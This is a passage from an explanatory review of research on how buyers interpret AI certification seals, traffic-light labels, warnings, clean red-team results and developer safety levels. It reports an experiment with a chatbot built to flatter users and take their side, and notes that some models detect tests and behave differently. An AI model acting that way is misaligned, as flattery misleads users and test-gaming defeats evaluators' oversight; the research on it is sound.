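In 2026, Wischnewski and colleagues went a step further and let people use the system. The 644 participants worked with an AI tool for identifying bacterial infestation. Some heard that it was certified, and the researchers varied how reliable it was. The results below come from OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by a company that sells AI services. Before using the tool, people who believed it was certified gave it an average trust rating of 3.53, compared with 3.19 for the uncertified tool. They also reported less vigilance, at 3.67 against 3.87. (The company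 advertises the first gap as a 10.7% increase in trust, which sounds like more than a third of a point on a rating scale.)

After people had used the tool, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. The tool's reliability in use mattered most. Stated accuracy lost influence in the same way in the speed-dating experiments. When the tool was unreliable, the certificate still lowered trust indirectly, because people had expected more of a certified tool and were more disappointed by its mistakes.

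Certification also seems to have helped people use the tool, since they followed its correct advice more often when it was certified, especially when the tool was unreliable. One explanation is that people who see a tool fail start to dismiss its good answers along with its bad ones, and a certificate makes them a little more patient. But users also need to reject wrong advice, and that patience could easily make this harder.

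A boost in trust that fades with use may do little harm to a household trying a free app. A council that has to sign a contract before trying the system has less protection, because the seal would influence officers before they had any experience of the product. The town would already be paying for the chatbot by the time officers judged it on its record instead of the seal.

### Red, yellow and green

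A missing seal is hard to interpret because the product may have failed the audit or the seller may never have applied. Labels with several levels, such as traffic-light labels on food, are meant to avoid this problem by showing poor results as well as good ones. The psychologist Christina Pfeuffer has tested such labels on AI products in two experiments.

Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people labels that rated the data security and privacy of smart fridges and voice assistants as low, intermediate or high. At higher levels, people trusted the product more, felt less anxious about it and said they would pay more. Labels in words produced more trust than graphical ones, but graphical labels led people to accept a larger price increase for a better level. Both kinds described the same levels, so a seller allowed to choose could pick the one that suited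 its sales pitch.

The later experiment was more like shopping. Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of 16 invented products with invented brand logos (*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*). Some products carried a red, yellow or green light and others had no label. Participants learned that the colour summed up how well a product met seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI. They got a short description of each criterion but were not told how well a product had to do on it to earn a given colour.

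Trust, acceptance and intention to use were lowest with a red label, higher with yellow and highest with green. When people saw two labels side by side, they said they would pay extra for the product with the better one. Advertising slogans such as "Listens. Thinks things through." made no difference, with or without a label, though a brochure that promised a specific saving might have. The labels also did not change people's opinions of the brands, possibly because each person saw each pairing of brand and label only once.

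The experiment supports the claim that people understand the colours on such labels and act on them, but not Pfeuffer's broader conclusion that the labels help people calibrate their trust. A computer assigned the colours at random to fictional products, so a green fridge was no better than a red one and there was no real difference for people's trust to track. The colour was also the most informative thing on the screen, whereas a real buyer would see it among prices, features and reviews. Nobody had to pay the extra price they named.

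People were apparently willing to rely on a grade without knowing how it was decided, which is convenient if the grade is sound. But if a product with excellent data protection and mediocre accuracy can earn a green light, buyers who care about accuracy will overestimate it, and they won't be able to tell from the label.

### What a missing label means

In both experiments, people rated unlabelled products about the same as products labelled with the middle level. Pfeuffer treats this as an unjustified bias and a reason to make labels compulsory.

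The bias is less clear than it looks. In the 2026 experiment, the three colours were equally common and a missing label had nothing to do with quality, so the middle was a good guess for someone with no information about a product. That explanation doesn't apply to the 2025 experiment, where people rated the unlabelled products before they had heard of the labels. But they had only an icon to go on, and many people would naturally choose the middle of the scale.

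In a real market, though, buyers would be wrong to treat a missing label as yellow, because sellers would decide whether to show it. Suppose a third of products would earn green, a third yellow and a third red. Sellers of green products will display the label, and sellers of red products will leave it off so that buyers assume yellow. Sellers of yellow products have nothing to gain from either choice. If they all leave the label off, half of the unlabelled products are red, and if they all display it, every unlabelled product is red. A buyer who understood this would take a missing label as a warning.

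This is a stronger argument for compulsory labels than the bias itself. It assumes that some products would score red and that their sellers know it, both of which seem likely. It also applies to the forms that US cities use. A seller may benefit from leaving the performance question blank on an AI FactSheet if officers assume that the missing figure is average.

### Why the experiments disagree

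Scharowski and colleagues found that a seal raised trust, while the 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues found no general effect. The issuer probably accounts for part of the difference. Scharowski's participants rated a label with published criteria and outside auditors, and Pfeuffer's were told that the criteria came from the European Commission, which makes rules for their countries. A seal may do nothing for people who don't trust its issuer. If a quarter of people trust the issuer, and the seal adds 10 points to their trust and none to anyone else's, the average rises by only 2.5 points. A study could easily miss that increase, although the seal has a considerable effect on some buyers.

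The comparisons available to participants may matter too. Scharowski's participants rated the same system without and with the label, and Pfeuffer's saw all three colours and unlabelled products in one session. In both cases the label stood out, and people could adjust their ratings to fit it. An officer who sees a single seal on one seller's website may hardly notice it, but an officer comparing five bids, two of them with a seal, is in much the same position as Pfeuffer's participants.

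Experience with the product explains the rest of the pattern fairly well. Labels had clear effects in the surveys by Scharowski and by Pfeuffer, where people judged products they had never used. In the 2026 experiment, the effect of certification on trust faded once people had watched the tool work. A seal from a trusted issuer will probably sway a buyer who has no other evidence and matter much less to someone who has used the product for a month, so these results shouldn't be averaged into a single answer about whether seals work.

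None of this shows whether the town should trust a particular seal. The officers can partly find out by asking for the audit criteria. If the criteria include no test of the chatbot's answers, the seal is evidence about something else, perhaps data protection, and they should give it weight only for that.

### Letter grades and risk levels

Several organisations now grade AI companies or products. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives AI developers letter grades for their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The highest overall grade in the summer 2025 edition was a C+. Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews media for families, gives AI products risk ratings, which a parent might well consult when choosing a homework tutor. No published experiment seems to have tested how buyers interpret these grades and ratings, or whether people who see them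 choose better systems.

Judging by Pfeuffer's results, buyers would probably trust a developer with a B more than one with a D, without asking what the letters measure. If they treat a missing grade as a middling one, a company left off a list topped by a C+ might look about as safe as the best company on it. The grades also describe companies rather than the products a town buys. A developer with good safety practices can make a chatbot that knows little about housing support, and another company may be the one selling it.

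A grade can improve decisions if it closely matches real quality. In the simulated market of AI systems, the rating of training-data quality worked like a two-level grade that was always accurate, and people who saw it earned much more. Real grades are much less reliable. Amsterdam's 1-to-5 ratings come from measured scores, but the same rating can stand for very different rates. The evidence from medicine is also weaker for labels that tell readers whether a number is good or bad than for the numbers themselves.

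The card by Bogucka and colleagues also contains a grade, which could mislead a buyer in a different way. A coloured bar at the top gives the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. The face-recognition checkout is "high risk" because of its extensive use of biometric identification, while the number plate reader is "limited risk". These levels depend on what a system is for, so the checkout would be "high risk" whether it misidentified one customer in a million or one in ten. A music recommender that is wrong half the time would still be "minimal risk". The card explains each level briefly, but an officer in a hurry could take "limited risk" to mean that the system rarely fails.

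The colours may add to the confusion. Bogucka and colleagues chose red for unacceptable risk, dark orange for high, yellow for limited and blue for minimal. They note that people often can't tell whether orange or yellow stands for the greater danger when the two appear together. Many of the Act's legal duties begin at the boundary between limited (yellow) and high (dark orange) risk.

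## How do people read hazards that come without a usable probability?

Suppose the town asks its chatbot's seller how often the system gives harmful answers. The seller doesn't give a rate, but promises a line under the chat window warning residents that AI can make mistakes. It also says that it found no harmful answers in 300 tests, and that the developer of the underlying model has published a safety report giving the model's risk level. The officers cannot turn any of this directly into an expected number of harmful answers a year. In experiments, warnings make people somewhat warier of AI but do little to help them decide when to use it. Nobody seems to have tested how buyers interpret a test that found no harmful answers or a developer's risk level, so the closest evidence on those comes from medicine.

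Sometimes nobody can supply a usable probability. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, point out that the usual advice on health risks, such as giving absolute rates, assumes a limited set of actions whose outcomes researchers can count. People can ask a general-purpose chatbot about anything, and its answers vary, so nobody can reliably say how often a question leads to harm. That rate is easier to measure for a council chatbot that answers from a fixed set of guidance, so buyers have good reason to press the seller for it.

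### "AI can make mistakes"

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning works better than the standard one. They recruited 500 US adults and showed 116 of them only the line "AI can make mistakes" under a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first worked through cards that each described one risk, gave an example of a flawed health conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. Some people got cards about the general risks of language models and others got cards about risks to health. About half also read how the models work, for example that they generate text by probability. Everyone then clicked through the same five conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

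Trust averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale among people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among those who had seen only the standard line. The health cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while explaining how the models work made no clear difference. The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a gap that could be due to chance.

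Zhou and colleagues regard the lower trust as a correction. They have some evidence, since among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most. But the researchers did not measure the quality of the chatbot's answers, so it is unclear whether 2.73 is closer to the right level of trust than 3.13 or already too low. The people with cards also rated the importance of each risk and wrote a short reflection before answering the questions about trust. Spending several minutes thinking about AI's faults might lower anyone's rating, and a longer warning on a screen that residents can ignore would probably have less effect.

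The effect depended on the task. People rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and an ordinary web search for each of five purposes. The cards shifted their preference towards search by about 0.3 standard deviations for both medical questions and help with managing a condition. The shift for mental health support was almost as large but fell just short of statistical significance. Preferences hardly changed for emotional companionship or advice on healthy living, and companionship was the only purpose for which every group preferred the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a chatbot's company for being immediate and free of judgement, which they can feel for themselves, whereas the risks on the cards are harder to see. If so, a warning might lead a parent to check a homework tutor's facts but have no effect on a child who talks to it out of loneliness.

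The cards lowered trust most among people who scored low on a two-question test of AI knowledge, which brought their trust closer to that of people who scored higher. Confidence about when to use a chatbot rose only among people with high scores, and it fell most among people who dislike effortful thinking. These analyses were exploratory, and three of the ten reported were significant, so they need repeating. People who had no good reason to feel sure about when to rely on a chatbot may be better off feeling unsure.

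The participants' written comments help explain why confidence did not rise. Many concluded they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. Some misread the examples, including one person who thought an AI could retrieve a real patient's medical records. Others gave different explanations for the poor answers. One blamed the version of the chatbot, noting that they paid $20 a month for ChatGPT.

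Moving a short disclaimer around the page may not achieve much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short texts on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the bottom or nowhere. They rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a five-point scale. The averages were between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with a disclaimer, and its position made no significant difference. But the average was 3.12 even for texts without one, so these ratings are not a reliable measure of how much a real disclaimer influences people. One respondent thought that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, and trusted it more. That could matter a good deal if it is common, but one comment in a survey this small doesn't show that it is.

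### A chatbot that always takes the user's side

A warning can change what people think of a system and still leave them open to its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, using a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The mildest stated only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

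The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any measure, perhaps because most people already assumed they were talking to a machine. This suggests that notices like those the EU's AI Act now requires may do little to protect people from bad advice. The two stronger banners lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not clearly change how far people thought they had been in the right, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends.

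The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. With the stronger banners, people's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity. Only the fall in perceived objectivity was statistically significant, but the results can't show that the two effects differ. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their data can't rule out an effect that large on people's belief that they were right. The evidence for a negligible effect is firmer for making amends, which the strongest banner is unlikely to have improved by more than 0.09. The most cautious reading is that the banners had small effects on people's opinions of the chatbot and even smaller effects, possibly none, on what they took from it.

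Everyone in this experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so it doesn't show how much the flattery influenced them. For that, Ibrahim and colleagues rely on earlier experiments, in which people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair a conflict than people who talked to an ordinary one.

### Errors that people could see for themselves

Warnings have worked better in a task where people could check the AI's advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people imagined that they were doctors classifying tissue samples. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined whether the patient had an invented disease. An AI system labelled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all of them samples in which the colours were split 60 to 40 in one particular direction. People then classified 25 more samples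 without the AI, to test whether they would keep making its mistake.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The second, with 198 people, compared a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased with no warning. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group who got the warning but no AI advice. The table gives the share of mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong (the rows for the second experiment average two subgroups of equal size):

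| Experiment and group | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning, no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had read a warning copied fewer of the AI's errors, but the benefit varied widely. The same general warning cut mistakes by about 13 points in the second experiment and by 3 in the third while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people in the third experiment once the AI was off, because the warned group then did not differ significantly from people who had never had its advice, while the unwarned group did. This is weak support, because the warned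 and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Both groups did far worse with the AI than people did without it.

The students who read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes than those who read "80% correct", as research on gain and loss framing would predict, but the gap could be due to chance. The only clear difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and those given no figure, in the second half of the period with the AI on.

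Students who read a warning estimated the AI's error rate less accurately than students who were given no figure. The true rate was 16.7%. Students given no figure estimated 22% on average, those who read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who read "80% correct" estimated 35%. The students given no figure also copied the most errors, so a warning can improve how people use a system while slightly worsening their estimates of its error rate.

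### What a warning can and cannot do

Whether people could check the AI's answer seems to explain much of the difference between these experiments. Anyone who looked carefully at a tissue sample could see that the AI was wrong, and people without its advice made the mistake only 4% of the time, so a warning only had to make them look. A lay person usually can't check a medical answer that way and can only ask elsewhere. Someone asking who was right in a quarrel has no picture to check and would prefer to be told that they were right. This explanation is an inference across studies that differ in many other ways. It also can't be complete, because Vicente and Matute cite an earlier experiment in which people followed an AI's wrong advice even though they had read about its limitations and knew they could overrule it.

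Ibrahim and colleagues offer other explanations for the chatbot that flattered people. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not change that feeling. Readers may also accept that a bias affects other people but doubt that it affects them. One of Zhou's participants wrote that none of the risks worried them personally, but they were concerned for others. A warning may also give people a false sense of understanding the system, which makes them rely on it more.

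A standing warning, like expressions of doubt added at random, appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help residents pick out the wrong ones.

The town could instead limit its warning to the subject where the chatbot does badly, and add something that a resident can do about it. With the invented test results from earlier, the warning might be:

> In our tests, this assistant got 8 out of 20 questions about housing support wrong. Please ring the housing team before you act on its answer.

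Zhou and colleagues recommend that warnings connect a risk to a concrete response. They cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages worked better when they came with information about how to respond. Nobody has yet compared a warning that does this with "AI can make mistakes" on a real chatbot and counted how many residents make a phone call.

### What 300 tests without a failure leave open

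The seller's claim of no harmful answers in 300 tests sounds like a rate of zero. How much it rules out follows from a short calculation. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance that one test goes well is 1 − p. The chance that all of n independent tests go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. Statisticians then look for the value of p at which a clean run would have been a surprise, and by convention they take a surprise to be something that happens 5% of the time:

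(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, a system that passes every test could still have a failure rate as high as about 3 divided by the number of tests. For 300 tests, the limit is 1%. The town gets 300 questions a day, so it would reach 50,000 answers in about five and a half months. At a 1% failure rate, 500 of those answers would be harmful.

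| Tests, with no failures | Rule of three | Exact limit | Harmful answers still possible in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | about 7,000 |
| 54 | 5.6% | 5.4% | about 2,700 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | about 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 50 |

The exact limits for 20 and 54 come from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on methods for testing AI evaluators. The paper reports its own results with no false alarms in this form and warns that they don't prove the evaluator never raises one. The rule of three slightly overstates the limit in small tests and is almost exact in large ones.

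The 500 is the upper end of the range consistent with the test result, not a forecast. The true number might be zero. It might also be 50, because a chatbot that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 would pass 300 tests without a failure about 74% of the time. An officer can conclude that the chatbot is unlikely to give harmful answers more often than 1 in 100, but has very little basis for judging whether the rate is above or below 1 in 1,000.

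Even the 1% limit holds only if the tests are independent and resemble what residents will ask. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out these conditions for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a harmful response. If the seller wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, the 300 tests may amount to little more than 30 independent ones, and the limit would be closer to 10%. If the testers wrote in tidy sentences, the result may not hold for a resident who writes in a panic about an eviction notice. The result also depends on what the testers counted as harmful, since a lenient marker will find fewer failures. Some models can detect a test and behave differently, and more questions of the same kind would not reveal that.

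Kaur then calculates how much a clean run should change a person's mind, using a set of 520 prompts as an example. If the model fails either 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 200, a clean run is about 14 times as likely from the safer version, which is strong evidence. If it fails either 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in 2,000, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer version and should barely change anyone's mind. The 520 prompts are therefore informative about common harms but nearly useless for rare ones. At the lower rates, a single harmful answer would be slightly more informative than the clean run.

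Testers who can tell safe systems from unsafe ones need far fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the system is nine times as likely to have come from the safe group. A standard set of prompts aimed at a harm that occurs 1 time in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence. If the attackers would succeed against 90% of both groups, their failure would not help distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. The rates are invented, but the town can usefully ask the seller whether the same testers have ever found a problem in a similar system.

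### How lay people read a clean result

No published experiment seems to have asked people without technical training what they think "no failures found" means in a test of AI. The nearest evidence concerns patients who receive a normal or negative medical result. *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results* reports a postal survey in which almost a quarter of women with a normal smear result believed that they definitely did not have cervical cancer, although a normal result makes cancer much less likely but does not rule it out.

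Li, Kalra and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this kind of false reassurance in *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests*. They gave 226 Australian adults information about a home test that either omitted its accuracy, included the manufacturer's figures, or explained its accuracy on a simplified page with icon arrays. The simplified page used results from people who had tested themselves at home, among whom the test had caught only 52% of infections. Participants then imagined testing negative when they had a sore throat and a runny nose after a dinner party where three other people had caught the virus. The researchers put the chance of being infected despite the negative result at 25%, though the figures they describe imply about 33%.

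Among people who had read nothing about accuracy, 49% said they would stay at home, compared with 63% of those who had read the simplified page. This difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range is from 2 points fewer to 30 points more. There is clearer evidence that the simplified page helped people understand one of the test's two accuracy figures, the share of uninfected people who correctly get a negative result. The page also gave different figures from the manufacturer's leaflet, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a clearer layout from that of a less favourable number.

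A buyer reading "no harmful answers" is in a similar position, and may find it harder. A reader who sees a count of failures can at least tell that there is a rate to work out, but when a test finds none, all the information is in the number of tests, which people tend to overlook. "None in 20" allows for 140 times as many failures as "none in 3,000". Researchers could find out whether buyers notice this difference by showing them clean results from tests of different sizes and asking how many harmful answers to expect in 50,000. If the estimates were all much the same, the buyers would be ignoring the size of the test.

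The seller can spare them the calculation:

> We asked 300 test questions and found no harmful answers. A test of this size can't rule out a rate as high as about 1 in 100, or 500 in 50,000 answers.

Few sellers will volunteer the second sentence, but an officer who remembers the rule of three can supply it.

### Levels and thresholds in safety reports

The problem of rare harms is worst for developers, because the hazards that concern them most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, should almost never occur in a test. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs in fewer than about 1.4 of every 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 prompts without that harm would not double the odds that a model has half that rate rather than the full rate. By this standard, Kaur found eight existing sets of tests adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic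 ones.

Developers tend to describe hazards that lack a usable probability by comparing test results with an earlier model's results or with a threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, a model reached "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A model at the High level needed adequate safeguards before release. Anthropic used numbered AI Safety Levels, each with stricter security and safeguards than the one below.

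A hazard level assigned as a precaution reflects both what a model can do and what its developer doesn't know. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model did. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. A reader who sees "High" could easily take it as a finding that the product is dangerous, when the developer means that it could not rule out the danger and has added safeguards.

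A town officer could also mistake a "High" rating in a developer's report for a probability, and people already attach the wrong numbers to words that do express probability, such as "rare". The officer could also confuse the rating with "high risk" in the EU's AI Act, which is unrelated. A council chatbot outside the Act's high-risk category could still run on a model that its developer rates as High.

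Buyers will probably respond to the labels, whatever they mean. Bonner and colleagues describe an experiment in which labelling a medical test result "positive" or "abnormal" changed people's sense of their risk, and what they intended to do, more than the number alone did. In another, people with low numeracy made more use of figures on the quality of care, and relied less on their mood, when the figures were labelled "poor" or "excellent". Labels can therefore help people use a number they would otherwise ignore. A label without a number is riskier, because a reader can't see whether a model only just reached a threshold or far exceeded it.

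### Ranges, expert estimates and "we don't know"

Some developers and experts give a figure for a hazard and admit that it is uncertain. Bonner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in such figures. One is chance. Even if a chatbot is known to be wrong in 2 answers out of 100, nobody can say which resident will get the next wrong one. The other is not knowing the exact rate. If a seller finds 20 wrong answers in 1,000, the true rate is probably between 1% and 3%, but if it finds 2 in 100, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%. A seller who prints only "2%" in both cases hides this difference.

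Medical researchers have mostly found that people dislike uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, a tendency known as ambiguity aversion. In the classic case, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, and the same holds if black wins. Bonner and colleagues report that people also avoid the option with the vaguer risk in experiments with imaginary medical choices. Formats such as ranges, confidence intervals and error bars affect understanding, trust and decisions in ways that vary considerably from study to study. Bonner and colleagues advise people who write for patients to be cautious about adding ranges, because readers may find them unpleasant and hard to understand, and nobody has established the best way to present them.

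Outside medicine, sources seem to lose little trust when they admit uncertainty. In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues gave readers facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of how uncertain those facts were. Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Most of the drop came from verbal statements, such as a remark that the figure could be higher or lower, rather than from numerical ranges. The participants did not have to make a choice, which may be why they were more tolerant of uncertainty than the people in the medical experiments.

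Suppose a purchasing officer has to choose between a seller that prints "2% of answers wrong" and one that prints "between 1% and 3%". An officer who is averse to ambiguity would favour the first, even if the first seller had tested its chatbot on 100 questions and the second on 1,000. The more careful seller would lose the sale for disclosing its uncertainty. A town buying a chatbot could remove that disadvantage by requiring every bidder to state the number of tests and the range, so that the seller who had tested least would show the widest range.

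Another difficulty with expert estimates is that experts disagree. In experiments published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people preferred sources who agreed on a vague answer to sources who gave precise but conflicting answers, and thought the conflicting sources less credible. This suggests that buyers would have more confidence in two specialists who both put the chance of a serious failure between 1% and 20% than in one who says 1% and another who says 20%, although they would learn about equally little from either pair.

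Developers can also rate the quality of the evidence behind a figure instead of giving a range. Some patient decision aids do this with stars or words such as "high" and "low", but most do not mention uncertainty that comes from the quality of the evidence. Bonner and colleagues found very little research on how these ratings affect decisions. One experiment suggests that labels help people understand whether uncertainty is high or low, but can also lead them to make choices that don't fit their values.

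Even less is known about what people do after reading such information. In *Reflecting on the Universal Meaning of Numbers in Health and Risk Communication*, an editorial on the Making Numbers Meaningful review, Schapira (2025) notes a shortage of studies on trust and changes in behaviour. Those are the outcomes that matter most when a developer admits that it could not rule out a hazard. A buyer might reject the product, ask what safeguards the developer has added, or assume that a company so frank about its doubts must have the problem under control.

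## Do numeracy, knowledge of AI or buying experience protect a buyer?

Most of the results so far are averages, which hide large differences between readers. People who are good with numbers make fewer mistakes with risk figures, and some clearer formats help them more than they help other readers. Knowledge of AI protects buyers less reliably, partly because it is hard to tell who has it. Professional buyers of services also respond to flattering wording.

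### Measuring numeracy

Health researchers often measure numeracy with an 11-question test that Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer published in 2001. *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension* describes it as perhaps the most widely used numeracy test. One question gives the chance of catching a virus as 0.0005 and asks roughly how many of 10,000 people will catch it (the answer is 5). A buyer has to do the same calculation to turn a chatbot's failure rate into an expected number of failures. Educated people find the test fairly easy, so it is better at identifying people with weak numeracy than at distinguishing good from very good.

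Other researchers ask people to rate their own numeracy. On the Subjective Numeracy Scale, people rate, for example, how good they are at working out the price of a shirt that is 25% off and how much they like information in the form of numbers. The scale has no maths problems and no right or wrong answers, as *Limitations of the S-TOFHLA in measuring poor numeracy* points out.

Studies disagree on how well self-ratings match test scores. *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension* cites work that found a close match. But *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) found almost no relation between self-rated mathematical ability and test scores among 205 online workers (a correlation of 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match). Self-ratings also reflect general confidence. In *Math Anxiety and Metacognition*, people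 who rated themselves highly did better on problems with numbers, but on a version that used letters they were more confident without doing better. An officer who claims to be good with figures may be right, but a town would learn more by giving the officer a calculation to do.

### How many adults have low numeracy

OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that, on average across 31 countries and economies, 25% of people aged 16 to 65 scored in the lowest two of six numeracy levels, from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile. People at Level 1, the higher of those two, can handle whole numbers, decimals and common percentages when a task states the maths plainly and takes one or two steps. Deciding whether 9 harmful answers in 300 tests is worse than 20 in 1,000 takes at least two steps, and a brochure does not set out the calculation.

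Only 1.7% of adults reached the survey's top level, at which people can judge whether a set of data supports or refutes a claim. A buyer has to make a similar judgment about a seller's test results, although reading a simple table is much easier than answering the survey's hardest questions.

Council officers probably do better than these averages, since the survey found higher numeracy among people with more education. A parent choosing a homework tutor could have any level of numeracy. Buyers also have to read the text around the numbers. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31% of adults on average scored in the lowest two levels for either literacy or numeracy, compared with 24% in England and 37% in the United States.

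### Who gains from a clearer format

Numeracy protects people from some effects of wording. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) describes an experiment in which less numerate people rated a risk of 10 in 100 as larger than a risk of 10%, while more numerate people rated the two the same. In another study it cites, more numerate people trusted a doctor more when the doctor gave a figure for the risk, and less numerate people trusted the doctor more without one. If buyers react the same way, a seller who leaves out the error rate may lose no trust among the customers who most need help to understand it. However, the 1-in-X effect was no weaker among people with high numeracy.

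It is less clear whose understanding improves when the format does. Chapman and Liu gave about 340 college students two problems of the same kind as the fraud alarm, one written in percentages and the other in natural frequencies. In one problem, 100 of 10,000 babies have Down's syndrome, and a prenatal test is positive for 90 of them and for 99 of the 9,900 unaffected babies. The right answer is that 90 of the 189 positive results, or 48%, are correct. The other problem asked how often a drunk driver's trip ends in an accident. The researchers split the students into two groups by their scores on the 11-question test:

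| Share of correct answers | Prenatal test, percentages | Prenatal test, natural frequencies | Drunk driving, percentages | Drunk driving, natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More numerate students | 1% | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| Less numerate students | 0% | 7% | 1% | 10% |

Giving the numbers as counts (natural frequencies) raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points among the more numerate students and by 7 to 9 points among the others. Some students who read the prenatal problem in counts answered "90 out of 10,000". They had found the number of correct positive results but divided it by all the babies instead of only those with a positive result.

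Research on icon arrays suggests the opposite. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) reviews an experiment with 513 people in the United States and 534 in Germany, chosen to represent each country's population. Participants read about an invented drug that halved the risk of dying from a heart attack. In one version, 80 of 800 untreated patients and 5 of 100 treated patients died. When the two groups of patients differed in size, 74% of less numerate people who saw only the numbers misjudged the drug's effect, compared with 42% of those who also saw icon arrays. Among more numerate people, the figures were 26% and 15%.

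The less numerate gained 32 points and the more numerate 11, but the more numerate had only 26 points to gain. As a share of errors, the arrays helped both groups equally, removing a little over 40% in each. In Chapman and Liu's experiment, by contrast, almost nobody could solve the problems in percentages, so the more numerate students had as much room to improve as the others and more skill to do so. Likewise, in *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, numeracy predicted who solved the version in counts but not who solved the version in percentages, probably because so few people solved the percentage version.

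The two tasks also differ in what the reader has to do. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* describes the idea that numerate people convert a figure into whatever form suits them, while less numerate people work with the figure they get. If so, an easier format should help less numerate people most when they only need to read the right number. In an experiment that Chapman and Liu cite, less numerate people chose better between hospitals when they saw nurses per 100 patients instead of patients per nurse, while the format hardly mattered to numerate people. In the prenatal problem, natural frequencies make the calculation easier, but a reader who understands every count still has to add 90 to 99 and compare 90 with the total.

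A picture may help with that step. In *Visual aids improve diagnostic inferences and metacognitive judgment calibration*, Garcia-Retamero, Cokely and Hoffrage (2015) asked 108 patients to interpret the results of three medical tests. Grids showing the counts helped the less numerate patients most, according to the editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, whereas in Chapman and Liu's study, which used the same kind of problem, more numerate people benefited most. One possible reason is that less numerate people tend to take in the picture as a whole, while more numerate people tend to count the icons, according to eye-tracking and similar research summarised in *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* Someone who looks at the whole grid can see, without adding anything up, that about half the coloured figures are false alarms.

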